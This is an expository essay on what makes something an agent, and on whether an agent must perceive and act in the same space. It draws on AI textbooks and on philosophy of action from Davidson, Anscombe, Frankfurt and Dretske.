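# What makes something an agent, and whether it must perceive and act in the same space

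## Agents, environments and what "the same space" can mean

In artificial intelligence, philosophy and biology, an agent is commonly understood as something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. The standard examples are people and other animals in nature, and robots, trading programs and chatbots among artificial systems. Researchers find the word useful because it describes all of these as systems that take in information about their surroundings and produce outputs that can change those surroundings.

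Definitions disagree about what else an agent needs. Some require that its actions affect what it later senses, while others require only that it take in information and produce behaviour. Put loosely, the stricter requirement is that an agent must perceive and act in the same space. A program that reads satellite pictures and prints a label for each may or may not meet this requirement, depending on what "the same space" means. The phrase has at least five meanings, which can give different answers even in ordinary cases.

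### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

A wall thermostat that controls a boiler has all the parts this discussion needs. Its sensor is the component that responds to the temperature of the room. In older models this is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms. An observation is whatever reaches a system through its sensors, in this case the current temperature reading. ("Perception" is a more demanding term, since many theories require more for perceiving than receiving a reading.) An action is the signal the system sends out, here "on" or "off". The warmth that follows is the action's effect. If the boiler has broken down, the thermostat still acts, but the action doesn't warm the room. The environment is whatever supplies the observations and receives the actions, which here includes the room, the boiler, the radiators and any open window.

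The remaining term is the policy, the rule by which past observations determine the next action. A thermostat that turned the boiler on below 20 and off otherwise would keep switching as the temperature hovered around 20, so thermostats have a gap between the two thresholds. The boiler might go on when the reading drops below 19.5 and off when it climbs above 20.5, with no change in between. A reading of exactly 20 therefore doesn't determine the action, because the boiler stays on while the room warms and off while it cools. The thermostat also has to remember whether the boiler is on, and this single bit is enough because it captures everything in the earlier readings that still affects the next action.

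This is why the usual formal definition of a policy uses histories. Roli writes it in the lecture slides *Intelligent agents* as f : P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of observations and A is the set of actions. The function takes everything the system has observed so far and returns its next action. The formula doesn't restrict what the observations are about or what the actions do.

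### Two textbook definitions

The best-known definition of an agent in artificial intelligence comes from *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors, which may be hands, motors or a screen. They use "perceiving" in an undemanding sense. In the third edition, a software agent's sensory inputs include keystrokes, file contents and network packets.

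If an agent is anything that "can be viewed as" sensing and acting in an environment, then every program is an agent. A payroll program, for example, reads the hours that each employee worked and prints payslips. We can call reading the hours sensing, printing the payslips acting, and whatever provides the input and receives the output the environment. Nothing in this argument is specific to payrolls, so it applies to any other program. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed this out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* and concluded that anyone who wants a useful contrast between agents and programs has to restrict at least one of the notions of environment, sensing and acting.

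Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is deliberately broad. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, and deny that it sorts the world into agents and everything else. In their examples, the square-root function of a calculator is an agent whose observations are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number, and a clock is a "degenerate" agent that moves its hands without observing anything. In the third edition they allow that a calculator can count as an agent when it displays "4" in response to "2 + 2 =", but add that this view would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The remark is still in the 2022 edition, from which I2AI's course notes *Environments & Agents* quote it. Such a broad definition cannot settle a disputed case, because it leaves open only whether describing the system as an agent is useful.

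The word "that" in the definition seems to bear on the same-space question, because the agent acts on *that* environment, the one it observes. If the environment is defined as whatever supplies the agent's inputs and receives its outputs, there can only be one, so the agent automatically observes and acts on the same environment. If the environment is something narrower, Russell and Norvig's own examples are hard to fit to the definition. They list a satellite image analyser as an agent whose environment is the downlink from an orbiting satellite and which acts by displaying a category for the scene. Displaying a category does nothing to the downlink. The analyser remains an agent only if its environment is widened to include whoever reads the display, and then the word "that" no longer excludes anything.

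The other standard textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a shorter definition. In the section *Agents and Environments* of the 2023 edition, an agent is "something that acts in an environment", and the examples include a person, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. On its own, this definition does not require sensing. The corresponding section of the first edition, *Agents*, also listed wind and gravity. There, Poole and Mackworth distinguished purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, from non-purposive ones, which they grouped together as "nature". They counted a thermostat as purposive because its design embeds a preference for a pleasant temperature, even if the thermostat arguably does not know it. The 2023 edition大 drops wind and gravity from the list but keeps the lamp.

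Poole and Mackworth follow their one-line definition with a more exact account, in which an agent consists of a body and a controller. The body turns stimuli into observations for the controller and turns the controller's commands into actions. Their running example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. It observes the price and the number of rolls in the cupboard, and its command is a number of rolls to order. It may order twelve at $2.10 and get none, because the shop has run out or the price has changed. (Their "command" corresponds to the action in the thermostat example, and their "action" is closer to the effect of that command.) They also require that a command depend only on observations received up to that moment, which excludes only controllers that use future observations.

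Both definitions require output into an environment, and Russell and Norvig's also requires input from it. Neither requires the input and output to be related in any particular way.

### Five readings

Someone who says that an agent must perceive and act in the same space might mean any of the following.

1. Observations and actions are signals of the same type.
2. Sensing and acting happen in one physical place.
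3. The system represents what it senses and what it does in a common internal code.
4. What the system senses bears on what its action will bring about. Call this the relevance link.
5. What the system does affects what it later senses. Call this the return link.

A translation app satisfies reading 1, since it takes in text and produces text. So does any software agent described at a low enough level; Russell and Norvig wrote in 1995 that its observations and actions are encoded bit strings. A robot with a camera does not satisfy it. In an example from *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (Zahedi and Ay, 2013), the observation is a matrix of pixels and the action is a number that a motor controller converts into current. Present-day AI agents are a mixed case. *Between the motion and the act* (von Csefalvay, 2025) describes them as taking in prompts and acting by generating text, calling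 other programs or running code, and only generating text is plainly the same kind of thing as a prompt.

The thermostat fails reading 1 as well, because its input is a temperature and its output is a switch signal. Every animal with eyes and muscles also fails, and a condition that excludes animals is a poor condition on agents. The condition is also too easy to meet. If a digital sensor replaces the metal strip, the reading and the command both travel as bits, so the thermostat passes reading 1 taken literally, although it heats the same room by the same rule as before. Whether two signals count as the same type depends on how finely somebody chooses to describe them, and it is hard to see why agency should depend on that choice.

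A more natural reading of "the same space" is the same physical place. A hand dryer in a public washroom qualifies, because it detects hands under its nozzle and blows warm air at the same spot. So does the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's toy world of two squares, which observes whether the square it stands on is dirty and can suck up the dirt there. A warehouse smoke detector that rings a bell at the fire station does not qualify, because it senses in one building and acts in another. A thermostat with a sensor in the hall that signals a boiler in the cellar qualifies if "place" means the house, but not if it means the room.

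Sensing and acting in the same place is a vague condition, and meeting it does not guarantee anything important. A porch lamp that lights up when the air drops below freezing, to warn visitors about ice, senses the porch and illuminates it. But its light doesn't change the temperature, so the lamp never senses any effect of what it does. A homeowner abroad who turns up the heating from her phone and watches the temperature reading climb does see the effect of what she did, though she is a thousand kilometres from the radiators. Zahedi and Ay avoid talk of distance with a more careful notion, the *Umwelt*, which is the part of a system's environment that the system can affect and that also affects the system. If "part" means the porch, the lamp still qualifies. Zahedi and Ay's definition excludes the lamp only if one divides the environment by properties, so that the porch's brightness and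 its temperature are different parts, and the definition is then no longer about place.

Reading 3 requires a system to represent what it perceives and what it does in the same internal format. A car's navigation system satisfies it, because the car's present position and the turn it recommends are both points on one stored map. The knee-jerk reflex does not satisfy it, because a tap stretches a muscle and a nerve signal makes the muscle contract without any common format that represents both the tap and the kick. Common-code theory in psychology is a claim of this kind about how people perceive and plan movements.

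Reading 3 is awkward as a test for agency because behaviour does not reveal whether a system passes. Russell and Norvig separate the agent function, which is the policy as an outside observer could tabulate it, from the agent program that carries it out. Their vacuum cleaner could run on an enormous table with an entry for every possible history of observations, or on a three-line rule, and behave identically. A third program could produce the same behaviour while marking both dirt and destinations on an internal map. Anyone who adopts reading 3 therefore has to accept that, of two machines with identical policies, one may be an agent and the other not. The old mechanical thermostat is also an odd case, because the bend of its metal strip both registers the temperature and closes the switch. This is as common as a code can be, yet no one considers it a sign of sophistication.

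Relevance is different in kind, because it concerns how the system is placed in the world. Someone who looks at the sky before deciding about an umbrella has the relevance link: dark clouds raise the chance that leaving the umbrella at home will end in a wet coat. Someone who picks lottery numbers from the licence plates of passing cars lacks it, because no plate changes the chance that a given ticket will win. To state it exactly, choose an outcome y, an action a and an observation s. The relevance link holds if, for at least one action,

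p(y | a, s) ≠ p(y | a),

where somebody sets the action from outside, so that the system's own habits do not leak into the comparison. In words: knowing the observation changes what one should expect the action to lead to.

This definition needs a named outcome. If y may be any fact about the next state of the world, practically every observation is relevant to something, if only because most of the cars on the road now will still be there a second from now. An observation can also be relevant without being used. A broken thermostat that keeps the boiler on whatever the reading still has a sensor whose readings bear on whether heating will make the room comfortable, but those readings don't affect what the thermostat does. Anyone who wants to base a definition of agency on the relevance link would presumably have to add that the policy responds to the observation.

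A person adjusting the tap in a shower has the return link, because she feels the water change when she turns the tap. A street lamp with a light sensor usually lacks it, because the sensor faces the sky and the installer has shielded it from the lamp. When the lamp comes on at dusk, the sensor goes on registering dusk. If lamplight falls on the sensor, the sensor registers brightness and the lamp goes off, then the sensor registers darkness and the lamp comes on again, so the lamp keeps flickering. The lamp, the sensor and the policy are the same in both cases, and only the mounting differs. The return link therefore depends on how a system is placed in its surroundings, and inspecting the device on a workbench would not reveal it.

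The street lamp also shows why correlation can't establish the return link. The sensor reads dark for hours after the signal "on" and bright for hours after the signal "off". The log of a properly shielded lamp would therefore show a nearly perfect association between its signals and its later readings, but only because nights are long. To test for the link, we can force the lamp on at midnight, then force it off, and see whether the sensor readings differ. Formally, the return link holds if there are two actions a and a′ such that setting one in place of the other changes the probability of some later observation.

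### The loop as a causal chain

Both links become easier to see on a diagram of what causes what. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a study of mathematical models of motivation, sets out the steps in order. A state of the world produces a sensor value. The sensor value changes the system's memory. The memory determines an action, and the action, together with the previous state of the world, produces the next state of the world, which produces the next sensor value. With w for the world, s for the observation, m for memory and a for the action, the first round looks like this:

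```
 WORLD     w0 ------------------------> w1 --------------> ...
           |                            ^ |
           |                            | |
           v                            | v
 SYSTEM    s0 ----> m1 ----> a1 --------+ s1 ----> m2 ----> ...
```

 relevance link (reading 4):   s0 <--- w0 ---> w1
 return link    (reading 5):   a1 ---> w1 ---> s1
```

For the thermostat, w0 is a cold room, s0 a reading of 18 °C, m1 the bit now set to "on", a1 the signal to the boiler, w1 a slightly warmer room and s1 a reading of 18.3 °C. The same chain appears in *Higher coordination with less control* (2009), a study of robots that learn to coordinate their movements. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) traces the idea to the earlier "function-circle" of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal selects certain stimuli from the outer world and responds to those.

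Four probabilities describe the whole loop, one for each kind of step:

- the sensor, p(s_t | w_t)
- the memory, p(m_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, m_t)
- the choice of action, p(a_{t+1} | m_{t+1})
- the world, p(w_{t+1} | a_{t+1}, w_t)

The second and third make up the policy, which belongs to the system. The first and last belong to the environment, as do the equipment's imperfections. If a motor turns slightly less than commanded, the shortfall counts as part of the environment's response.

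On the diagram, the return link is a path that follows the arrows from the action through the new state of the world to the next observation. This may take more than one step; a radiator, for example, needs a few minutes. The relevance link is a fork. The clouds cause both what the person at the window sees and what will happen to her coat. Her observation is informative about the outcome because the two have a common cause in w0, even if no arrow runs from her actions to her observations.

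Zahedi and Ay consider, for a different purpose, two extreme worlds that each remove one of the links. In the first, the action makes no difference to the next state of the world, w′, so p(w′ | w, a) = p(w′ | w). This removes the return link, because the system has no effect on the world for its sensors to register. In the second, the present state makes no difference to the next one, so p(w′ | w, a) = p(w′ | a). The relevance link is then missing, at least for the next step, because observing the present state gives no information about what an action will lead to. The converse fails in both cases, since a link can be missing in a world that isn't extreme in this way. The shielded street lamp, for example, changes the world by lighting the pavement but has no return link, because its sensor registers none of the change.

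A system can therefore have either link without the other. In the remaining case, someone playing a slot machine has only the return link. What she sees next depends on whether she pulls the lever, but she can't use the symbols now showing to predict what the next pull will pay.

| | Return link | No return link |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance link** | Thermostat | Shielded street lamp |
| **No relevance link** | Slot-machine player | Lottery player copying licence plates |

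For the two gamblers, the table covers only their observations of the symbols and the plates. People use many senses at once, so a person with no return link at all would have to be unable to see or feel her own hands.

That last point matters for machines as well. Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt and drops them into bins. They class its task as episodic, meaning that it observes once and acts once for each part, and that nothing it did earlier affects the next episode. An inspector that spots defective parts on an assembly line has the same kind of task, because its verdict on one part doesn't affect whether the next is defective. But the part-picking robot's sensors include joint-angle sensors in its own arm, and those readings change every time the arm moves. The robot therefore has a return link through its body but none through the belt.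 Zahedi and Ay would count the arm as part of the world, since on their account only the signals are internal to the system, so the path from the robot's action to its joint sensors would leave the agent. Poole and Mackworth count the body as part of the agent, so on their account the path would stay inside it.

However one defines "the same space", a system should not count as perceiving and acting in it just because information about its actions is passed along internally. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, the memory receives a copy of each action alongside the sensor value, so the system has a record of what it did. A street lamp could keep such a record and still be unable to sense its own light.

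The return link can also run through other people. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, the opening chapter of Poole and Mackworth's book, treats a diagnostic system as an agent even though it observes and acts through people. Whether such a system has a return link depends on what its users do with it. If a doctor types in symptoms and the system names a disease, the exchange is over. If the system can ask for a blood test, and the doctor draws the blood and types in the result, the system has influenced its own next observation. Russell and Norvig make nearly the same point when they say that medical diagnosis is episodic if the task is to choose a diagnosis from given symptoms, but not if the task includes proposing tests.

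Both textbooks emphasise actions like that one. Russell and Norvig use the term "information gathering" for actions an agent takes to change what it will observe, such as a pedestrian looking both ways, and they treat it as an important part of rationality. The section *Agents* in the second edition of Poole and Mackworth's book gives the example of opening a cupboard to find out what is inside. No system without a return link can do this. Yet neither textbook includes the link in its definition of an agent, and Russell and Norvig put the satellite image analyser, which has no such link, in the same table as the part-picking robot.

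Most of the serious disagreement about sensing and acting in the same space is about these two links. People who say the image analyser is not an agent because it never acts on the world in its pictures are almost certainly objecting to the missing return link, which Franklin and Graesser, among others, include in their definition. A defender of the analyser can reply that the picture bears directly on whether the printed label will be right, and that an agent's sensing and acting need no closer connection than this. A third possibility is that neither link is required, and that the slot-machine player and the collector of licence plates are also agents, but badly informed ones.

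## Acting for a reason, with or without watching the result

Philosophers who write about agents usually begin with people, and they require an agent to do more than produce effects. If a sleeper rolls over and knocks a glass off the bedside table, her body has moved the glass, but most philosophers would deny that she did anything. The usual explanation is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and the sleeper wasn't exercising that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency* calls this the standard conception and credits it to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose main works on the subject appeared in 1957 and 1963. Both explained all other kinds of action in terms of intentional action. Neither made perceiving the result part of the definition, so any requirement that agents perceive what they bring about has to follow from something else in their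 accounts.

### Davidson's ten copies

Suppose you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know was in the house. For Davidson, this is one event with two descriptions. You did it intentionally under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is something you did, even if the burglar slips out quietly and you never find out.

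Davidson then had to explain what makes an event intentional under a description. In a 1963 essay, the first in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he answered that the right mental states must have caused it. The agent needs a "pro attitude", such as a desire to light up the room, and a belief that flipping the switch will do that (Di Nucci, 2013, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). Davidson called the pair a primary reason. The belief has to concern the action under the description being explained. A belief about "turning on the light" would not explain why someone flipped the switch under the description "flipping the switch".

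Both halves of a primary reason must be in place by the time the action begins, because one or both of them cause it. The result comes later, so neither half is a perception of it. The belief doesn't have to be true. If the bulb has burned out, the person at the switch has still flipped it intentionally, in order to light the room.

On Davidson's account, the lottery player who copies numbers from licence plates is an agent, because she writes them down out of a desire to win and a belief that they are lucky. She is an agent even though she has no relevance link. Davidson's account therefore requires neither of the two links between sensing and acting. It comes closest to reading 3, the common internal code, because the contents of an agent's beliefs must be logically related to the description of what she does. But this condition concerns what her beliefs are about, and Davidson drew no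 conclusion from it about how a brain encodes sights and movements.

The burglar case shows only that an agent can be unaware of an effect she never intended. Davidson's best-known example on this point concerns an effect the agent is trying to produce. A man writes on the top sheet of a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between, pressing hard because he wants ten legible copies. He can't see the lower sheets, and he has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the tenth. Davidson argued that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Speaks (2009) explains in *Davidson on pure intending* that Davidson used the example against the theory that intending to do something consists in believing that one will do it.

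The copier does have a return link, since pressing or lifting the pen makes a difference to what he sees on the top sheet and feels in his fingers. What he lacks is any observation of the tenth copy. A stricter requirement than the return link would be that the agent can observe the outcome she is after. If y is that outcome, a is the action and s′ is a later observation, the stricter requirement is that for some such observation

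p(s′ | a, y) ≠ p(s′ | a, not y).

Once we know what the agent did, her later observations still depend on whether it worked. The copier's don't, because given how hard he pressed, the top sheet looks the same whether or not the tenth copy is legible.

Many ordinary actions fail the stricter requirement that an agent perceive the effect she intends. Davidson discussed a poisoner whose victim dies long after drinking the poison. His puzzle was about when the killing takes place, but the case also shows that a killer can be on another continent, or dead himself, when the victim dies. Someone who makes a will can intentionally provide for her children, even though the will takes effect only after her death, when she can't perceive the result.

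Speaks asks whether the man in the carbon-copy case really has the intention that Davidson gives him. Perhaps he only hopes for ten copies, and all he does intentionally is press hard, which he can feel himself doing. But Davidson claims only that if the copies are coming out, the man isn't producing them by accident, since they are the whole point of his pressing. This seems right for ten sheets. It would be much less convincing for a hundred, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win, and wins, has not won intentionally. This doubt is about how much luck an intentional action can involve. It doesn't support the view that the man has to look, because a man who was certain that his pen could mark ten sheets wouldn't need to lift them and check either.

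Some actions have no outward effect to perceive. For example, a woman lying awake may decide to resign without changing anything in her environment. According to the philosopher Alfred Mele, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her deciding is an action because she intends to settle what to do, even though she did not intend beforehand to reach this particular decision. The textbook definitions in the previous section require output into an environment, so they would not count her decision as an action until she acted on it.

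### Anscombe's closed eyes

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe approached intentional action through the agent's knowledge of it. Someone writing on a blackboard can say what she is doing without first looking at her hand. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. It is not enough by itself to make a movement intentional. People who jerk as they drop off to sleep know without observation that they jerked, but they don't know the cause in that way. Someone acting intentionally can usually also give her reason.

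In Anscombe's example, a person writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. The words may slope or overlap, but she doesn't need to look to know which words they are. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes Anscombe's sentence that observation is "merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing". In the same sentence, Anscombe takes it for granted that the agent already has "knowledge or opinion about the matter" she is dealing with. The writer has to know that there is a board in front of her and chalk in her hand, and she presumably learned this by looking. What she has perceived therefore bears on what her movements will bring about. This is a relaxed form of reading 4, the relevance link, in which the agent relies on earlier observation of the setting and doesn't have to keep observing.

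Anscombe accepted that feedback can be useful, as another of her examples shows. She imagined a mechanism that keeps a moving object level as long as someone pumps a handle in the right way. With practice, the person can say that they are keeping the object level, though they could hardly describe what their arm is doing. They would probably have to watch the object while learning, and perhaps afterwards too. Anscombe's point is that keeping the object level is what the person is doing, not an effect they infer from their arm's motion. The example also counts against reading 2, since the action the person knows best is at some distance from their body.

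*Blind vision* (2010), a blog post, discusses the philosopher John McDowell's question of what the writer with closed eyes knows if someone has treated the board so that chalk leaves no mark. Anscombe wrote that an agent's knowledge is independent of what happens. She also wrote "I do what happens". *The World and the Will* explains that this means there is no distinction between my writing a sentence and the sentence's getting written, as long as that is how I would describe what I am doing. No sentence appears on the treated board, so the writer can't know that she is writing one.

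One response is that she only ever knows that she is trying. A tampered blackboard can't make that knowledge false, but it is knowledge of something inside her, and Anscombe set out to describe knowledge of what is happening in the world. McDowell instead holds, in a passage that Ozaltun quotes, that there is knowledge in intention only if what the agent says she is doing is really happening. On this view, she knows what she is writing when the chalk works and only thinks she knows when it doesn't. Ozaltun argues that this is consistent with Anscombe's other claims, including that the agent knows without observation. If so, Anscombe's account requires the effect to occur but does not require the agent to check that it does.

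Xu attributes to Anscombe the claim that anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that she is doing it. This claim is false if Davidson is right that a man can intentionally make ten carbon copies without knowing that he is making them. A defender of Anscombe could reply that a man who was really set on ten copies would check the sheets and write the page again if the last one was blank. He can then say that he is making ten copies, just as a builder who has laid only the foundations can say that he is building a house. This is a reasonable account of most copying, but it reintroduces observation, because the man has to look at the sheets to find out whether to go on. It also doesn't cover a man who has only one chance to make the copies.

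Philosophers disagree about how deep the conflict goes. On the standard interpretation, Davidson denied that action requires any special awareness. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, thinks this interpretation overlooks that Davidson also took the agent to have a belief about the particular action. Even if Hunter is right, this belief is not an observation of the result.

### From the falling climber to feedback

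The strongest reason to think that agents need to sense their effects comes from a problem Davidson raised for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally, or perform any action at all. Philosophers call this a wayward, or deviant, causal chain.

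It is possible to build an argument for feedback on this case:

1. The right belief and desire can cause the right movement without the movement being an action.
2. What is missing in such cases is the agent's control over the movement.
3. To have control over a movement is to guide it, which means being able to correct it if something pushes it off course.
4. Nobody can correct a movement without sensing how it is going.
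5. Therefore an agent must be able to sense the effects of what she does.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Davidson came to doubt that he could specify the right way for a reason to cause an action. In the introduction to his essays, he admitted that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

Di Nucci defends the second premise, that control is what is missing, with the climber and another well-known case. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted this death and caused it, but he had no control over the pigs. Di Nucci concedes that an intuition about control doesn't automatically belong in a theory of action, because a purely causal account might explain the intuition. Several philosophers have tried to give such an account. Mele and Paul Moser, for instance, require the agent to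 be "suitably guided" by a plan, though "guided" may already contain the notion of control that they need to explain.

The climber example gives little support to the claim that control requires feedback. The climber feels the rope slide, and he would feel it stop if he tightened his grip. He has feedback and even observes the outcome he wished for, yet he isn't acting. The man with the carbon paper is acting even though he cannot observe the outcome. The climber's problem lies somewhere in how his wish led his hands to loosen, and more perception wouldn't fix it.

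The third premise comes from Harry Frankfurt, who proposed in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that we should ask whether the agent is guiding a movement while it happens, rather than look for the movement's causes. He called behaviour purposive when it is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces, but purposive behaviour is not always action. Carter cites Frankfurt's example of the pupil, which widens as the light fades. The widening is purposive, but a mechanism in the person guides it, rather than the person herself. It also involves feedback, since a wider pupil lets in more light and the eye responds to the light it receives. A system can therefore sense an outcome and correct it without anyone performing an action.

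Frankfurt thought that other animals can guide their movements too. He compared a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs may move the same way in both cases, and presumably the spider can feel them in both, but only the first spider is moving them. *On Action and Integration* discusses a related proposal by the philosopher John Hyman, who holds that a person acts only when her motor and cognitive systems are working together. This condition would exclude the pupil, and arguably the climber. It concerns connections within the person and does not mention feedback through the outside world.

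### A driver who does nothing

The remaining premise is that guidance requires sensing how the movement is going. Frankfurt's own example of a driver coasting downhill is a good test of it. Gravity alone is moving the car, and the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Frankfurt held that the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so more or less effectively. The feedback that would prompt a correction may never come. Di Nucci thinks a theory of action needs this passive kind of control, because explaining action in terms of control would be circular if controlling a movement were itself something the agent does.

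The driver shows that guidance doesn't require corrections. He still has a return link throughout the descent, even though he doesn't use it. If he pressed the brake, he would see the hedges go by more slowly.

If someone disconnects the brakes and steering without the driver knowing, he still sees the road and is just as prepared to intervene, but he no longer can. On Frankfurt's account, he has stopped guiding the car. If the controls work but the driver is blindfolded, he can brake but can't tell when he should. He couldn't intervene effectively on a road with bends, so guidance seems to need some sensing.

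Frankfurt's definition does not require the driver to sense the effects of what he does. Suppose the blindfolded driver has a passenger who reads out the bends from a survey of the road and the gusts from a wind gauge, and that the driver has learned how far to turn the wheel for each. He compensates for forces that would otherwise take the car off the road, without observing where the car is. Engineers call this feedforward control: correcting an outcome by sensing its causes rather than the outcome itself. It would fail on a long road, because small errors add up and nothing corrects them. It could work on a short hill, and the driver would then be guiding the car by Frankfurt's definition.

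The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Guidance requires only that the agent can sense something that bears on what her intervention would achieve, and that she would respond to it. This is reading 4 plus a policy that uses what the agent senses. The return link of reading 5 is the best way to deal with disturbances that nobody can foresee, which is probably why feedback and control so often seem to be the same thing.

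One influential model of motor control, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that moving our arms properly depends only partly on feeling them. In this model, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict how the limb will move. It then compares the predicted path with the intended path and with the actual path as sensed. The brain can make the first comparison before any sensation comes back. Patients who have lost bodily sensation provide some of the evidence on how well people can manage without sensory feedback.

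Some philosophers who are dissatisfied with Davidson don't adopt Frankfurt's guidance theory either. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes the existing versions of that theory and recommends another of Frankfurt's ideas, that actions and mere movements are different in kind from the start. The paper argues that Anscombe takes this difference seriously. On her account, as we have seen, an agent can act with her eyes closed.

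### Agents without reasons

Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, so a spider is a problem for his account. Others attribute these states to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" (discussed again in a later section) makes successful prediction the only test. Another option is to accept Davidson's account of intentional action but deny that it covers every kind of agent. In *Agency*, a short survey of the field, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary agents. She then asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency.

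Starting there matters for the question about perceiving and acting. Davidson needed neither link because the agent's beliefs connected what she did to what she wanted, even when those beliefs were false. An organism without beliefs needs some other connection for its movements to count as its own actions. Pacherie's criticism of the classical approach therefore means that readings 4 and 5 are worth reconsidering, even for someone who has rejected them for human beings, though it does not by itself commit Pacherie to any of the five readings.

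In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), Tyler Burge counted a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, as an agent when it swims by beating its cilia in coordination. He did so because the swimming comes from the whole organism's central capacities, rather than from a process in one of its parts, and has a function in the organism's life. Ferrero's *Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022) summarises his proposal as deriving natural functions and norms from the flourishing of living things.

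Burge also distinguished perceiving from merely being sensitive to something. A review of his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as granting that, anatomically and physiologically, there is a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light up to human vision. He nevertheless took perception to be a distinct natural kind, which a great many organisms lack. In his sense of "perceive", some agents perceive nothing, so being an agent cannot require perceiving and acting in the same space, on any of the readings. If the word covers mere sensitivity, a swimming paramecium does normally have a return link, because swimming takes it into water with a different chemistry, but that link is not why Burge counted it as an agent.

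Helen Steward sets a stricter standard for agency. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) she argues that many animals are agents because they are self-movers. An agent in her sense can move something that we would naturally regard as its body, has some kind of point of view, can want or try to do things at least in a rudimentary way, and settles for itself how parts of its body will move. An animal settles whether its leg moves only if earlier events have not already made the movement inevitable, so on her view a deterministic world would contain no agents. If the temperature and acidity of the water fixed exactly how a paramecium swims, the paramecium would settle nothing, and Burge's example would not be an example of an agent.

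Steward's view somewhat resembles reading 2, the shared place, because the animal perceives from the position of the body it moves. That place is the animal itself, however, and she doesn't require the animal to sense its effects elsewhere. Most animals can feel their own limbs, so they have a return link through the body, but her conditions concern where a movement comes from. Settling a movement means that earlier events have left it open, so a creature could settle a movement and sense nothing of what happened next.

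Of these philosophers, only Fred Dretske gives the return link an essential role, and he places it in the agent's past learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he described a piece of behaviour as a process in which something inside an animal causes a movement. He argued that, in purposive behaviour, learning explains why that internal state causes that movement. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he described a bird that eats a Monarch butterfly and becomes violently sick because the butterfly had fed on poisonous milkweed. The bird then avoids anything that looks like a Monarch. An internal state that indicates "butterfly of that kind" now controls what the bird does, and it came to do so because of what it indicates, so Dretske says that the bird avoids the butterfly because of what it thinks.

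A thermostat's metal strip also indicates something and controls something, but an engineer connected the two. In a plant that changes colour with the season, natural selection made the connection. In the bird, the connection came from its own experience, and the learning depended on a return link, because the bird had to eat a Monarch and be made sick by it. Once the bird has learned, it no longer needs that link. If it never touches a Monarch again, it learns nothing more about how Monarchs taste, and it will also avoid the Viceroy, a lookalike that Dretske took to be perfectly good food, without discovering its mistake. Dretske's account thus requires reading 4 for the indicator to have been worth learning from, and reading 5 only during the learning. A drawback is that two birds with exactly the same policy may differ in whether they act for a reason, if one learned to avoid Monarchs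 and the other hatched already avoiding them.

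## The requirement that actions affect later perceptions

Dretske's bird needs its actions to affect its later perceptions only while it is learning, but Franklin and Graesser require this of an agent at all times. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts "so as to effect what it senses in the future". (They evidently meant "affect".) In 1996, when people had begun to describe many kinds of software as agents, they wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary programs.

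### What each condition excludes

Their test case, the payroll program, fails two of the conditions. Its output "would not normally" affect what it senses later, since printing payslips doesn't change the hours in next month's file. It also fails to act over time, because it runs once and then goes into what they call a coma until someone starts it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected her words as she typed might well be an agent. The requirement to act over time also excludes some groups. If several scheduling programs work together only to arrange one meeting, each may be an agent, but the group doesn't last long enough to be one.

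A programmer could easily fix the payroll program's second failing. Franklin and Graesser, discussing a definition from IBM, wonder about a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. If the program instead runs all the time and checks the calendar, it acts over time. We can also describe paying the staff as its agenda, because Franklin and Graesser allow a designer to supply one. The program then fails only the condition in their definition that its actions affect what it later perceives.

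They explain the return link by saying that an agent's current actions may affect its later sensing, and they treat this as equivalent to saying that its actions affect its environment. The two are different, as the shielded street lamp showed. The payroll program also affects its environment whenever it pays an employee, so it would meet the condition if that were enough. The condition has to be that an agent's actions affect what it later senses.

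Franklin and Graesser's other example is a robot with only visual sensors. They say it is not an agent in the dark but becomes one again when somebody turns on the lights, although nothing inside it has changed. They conclude that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" is less strict, because Franklin and Graesser read it as requiring only that there be some environment in which the system senses and acts.

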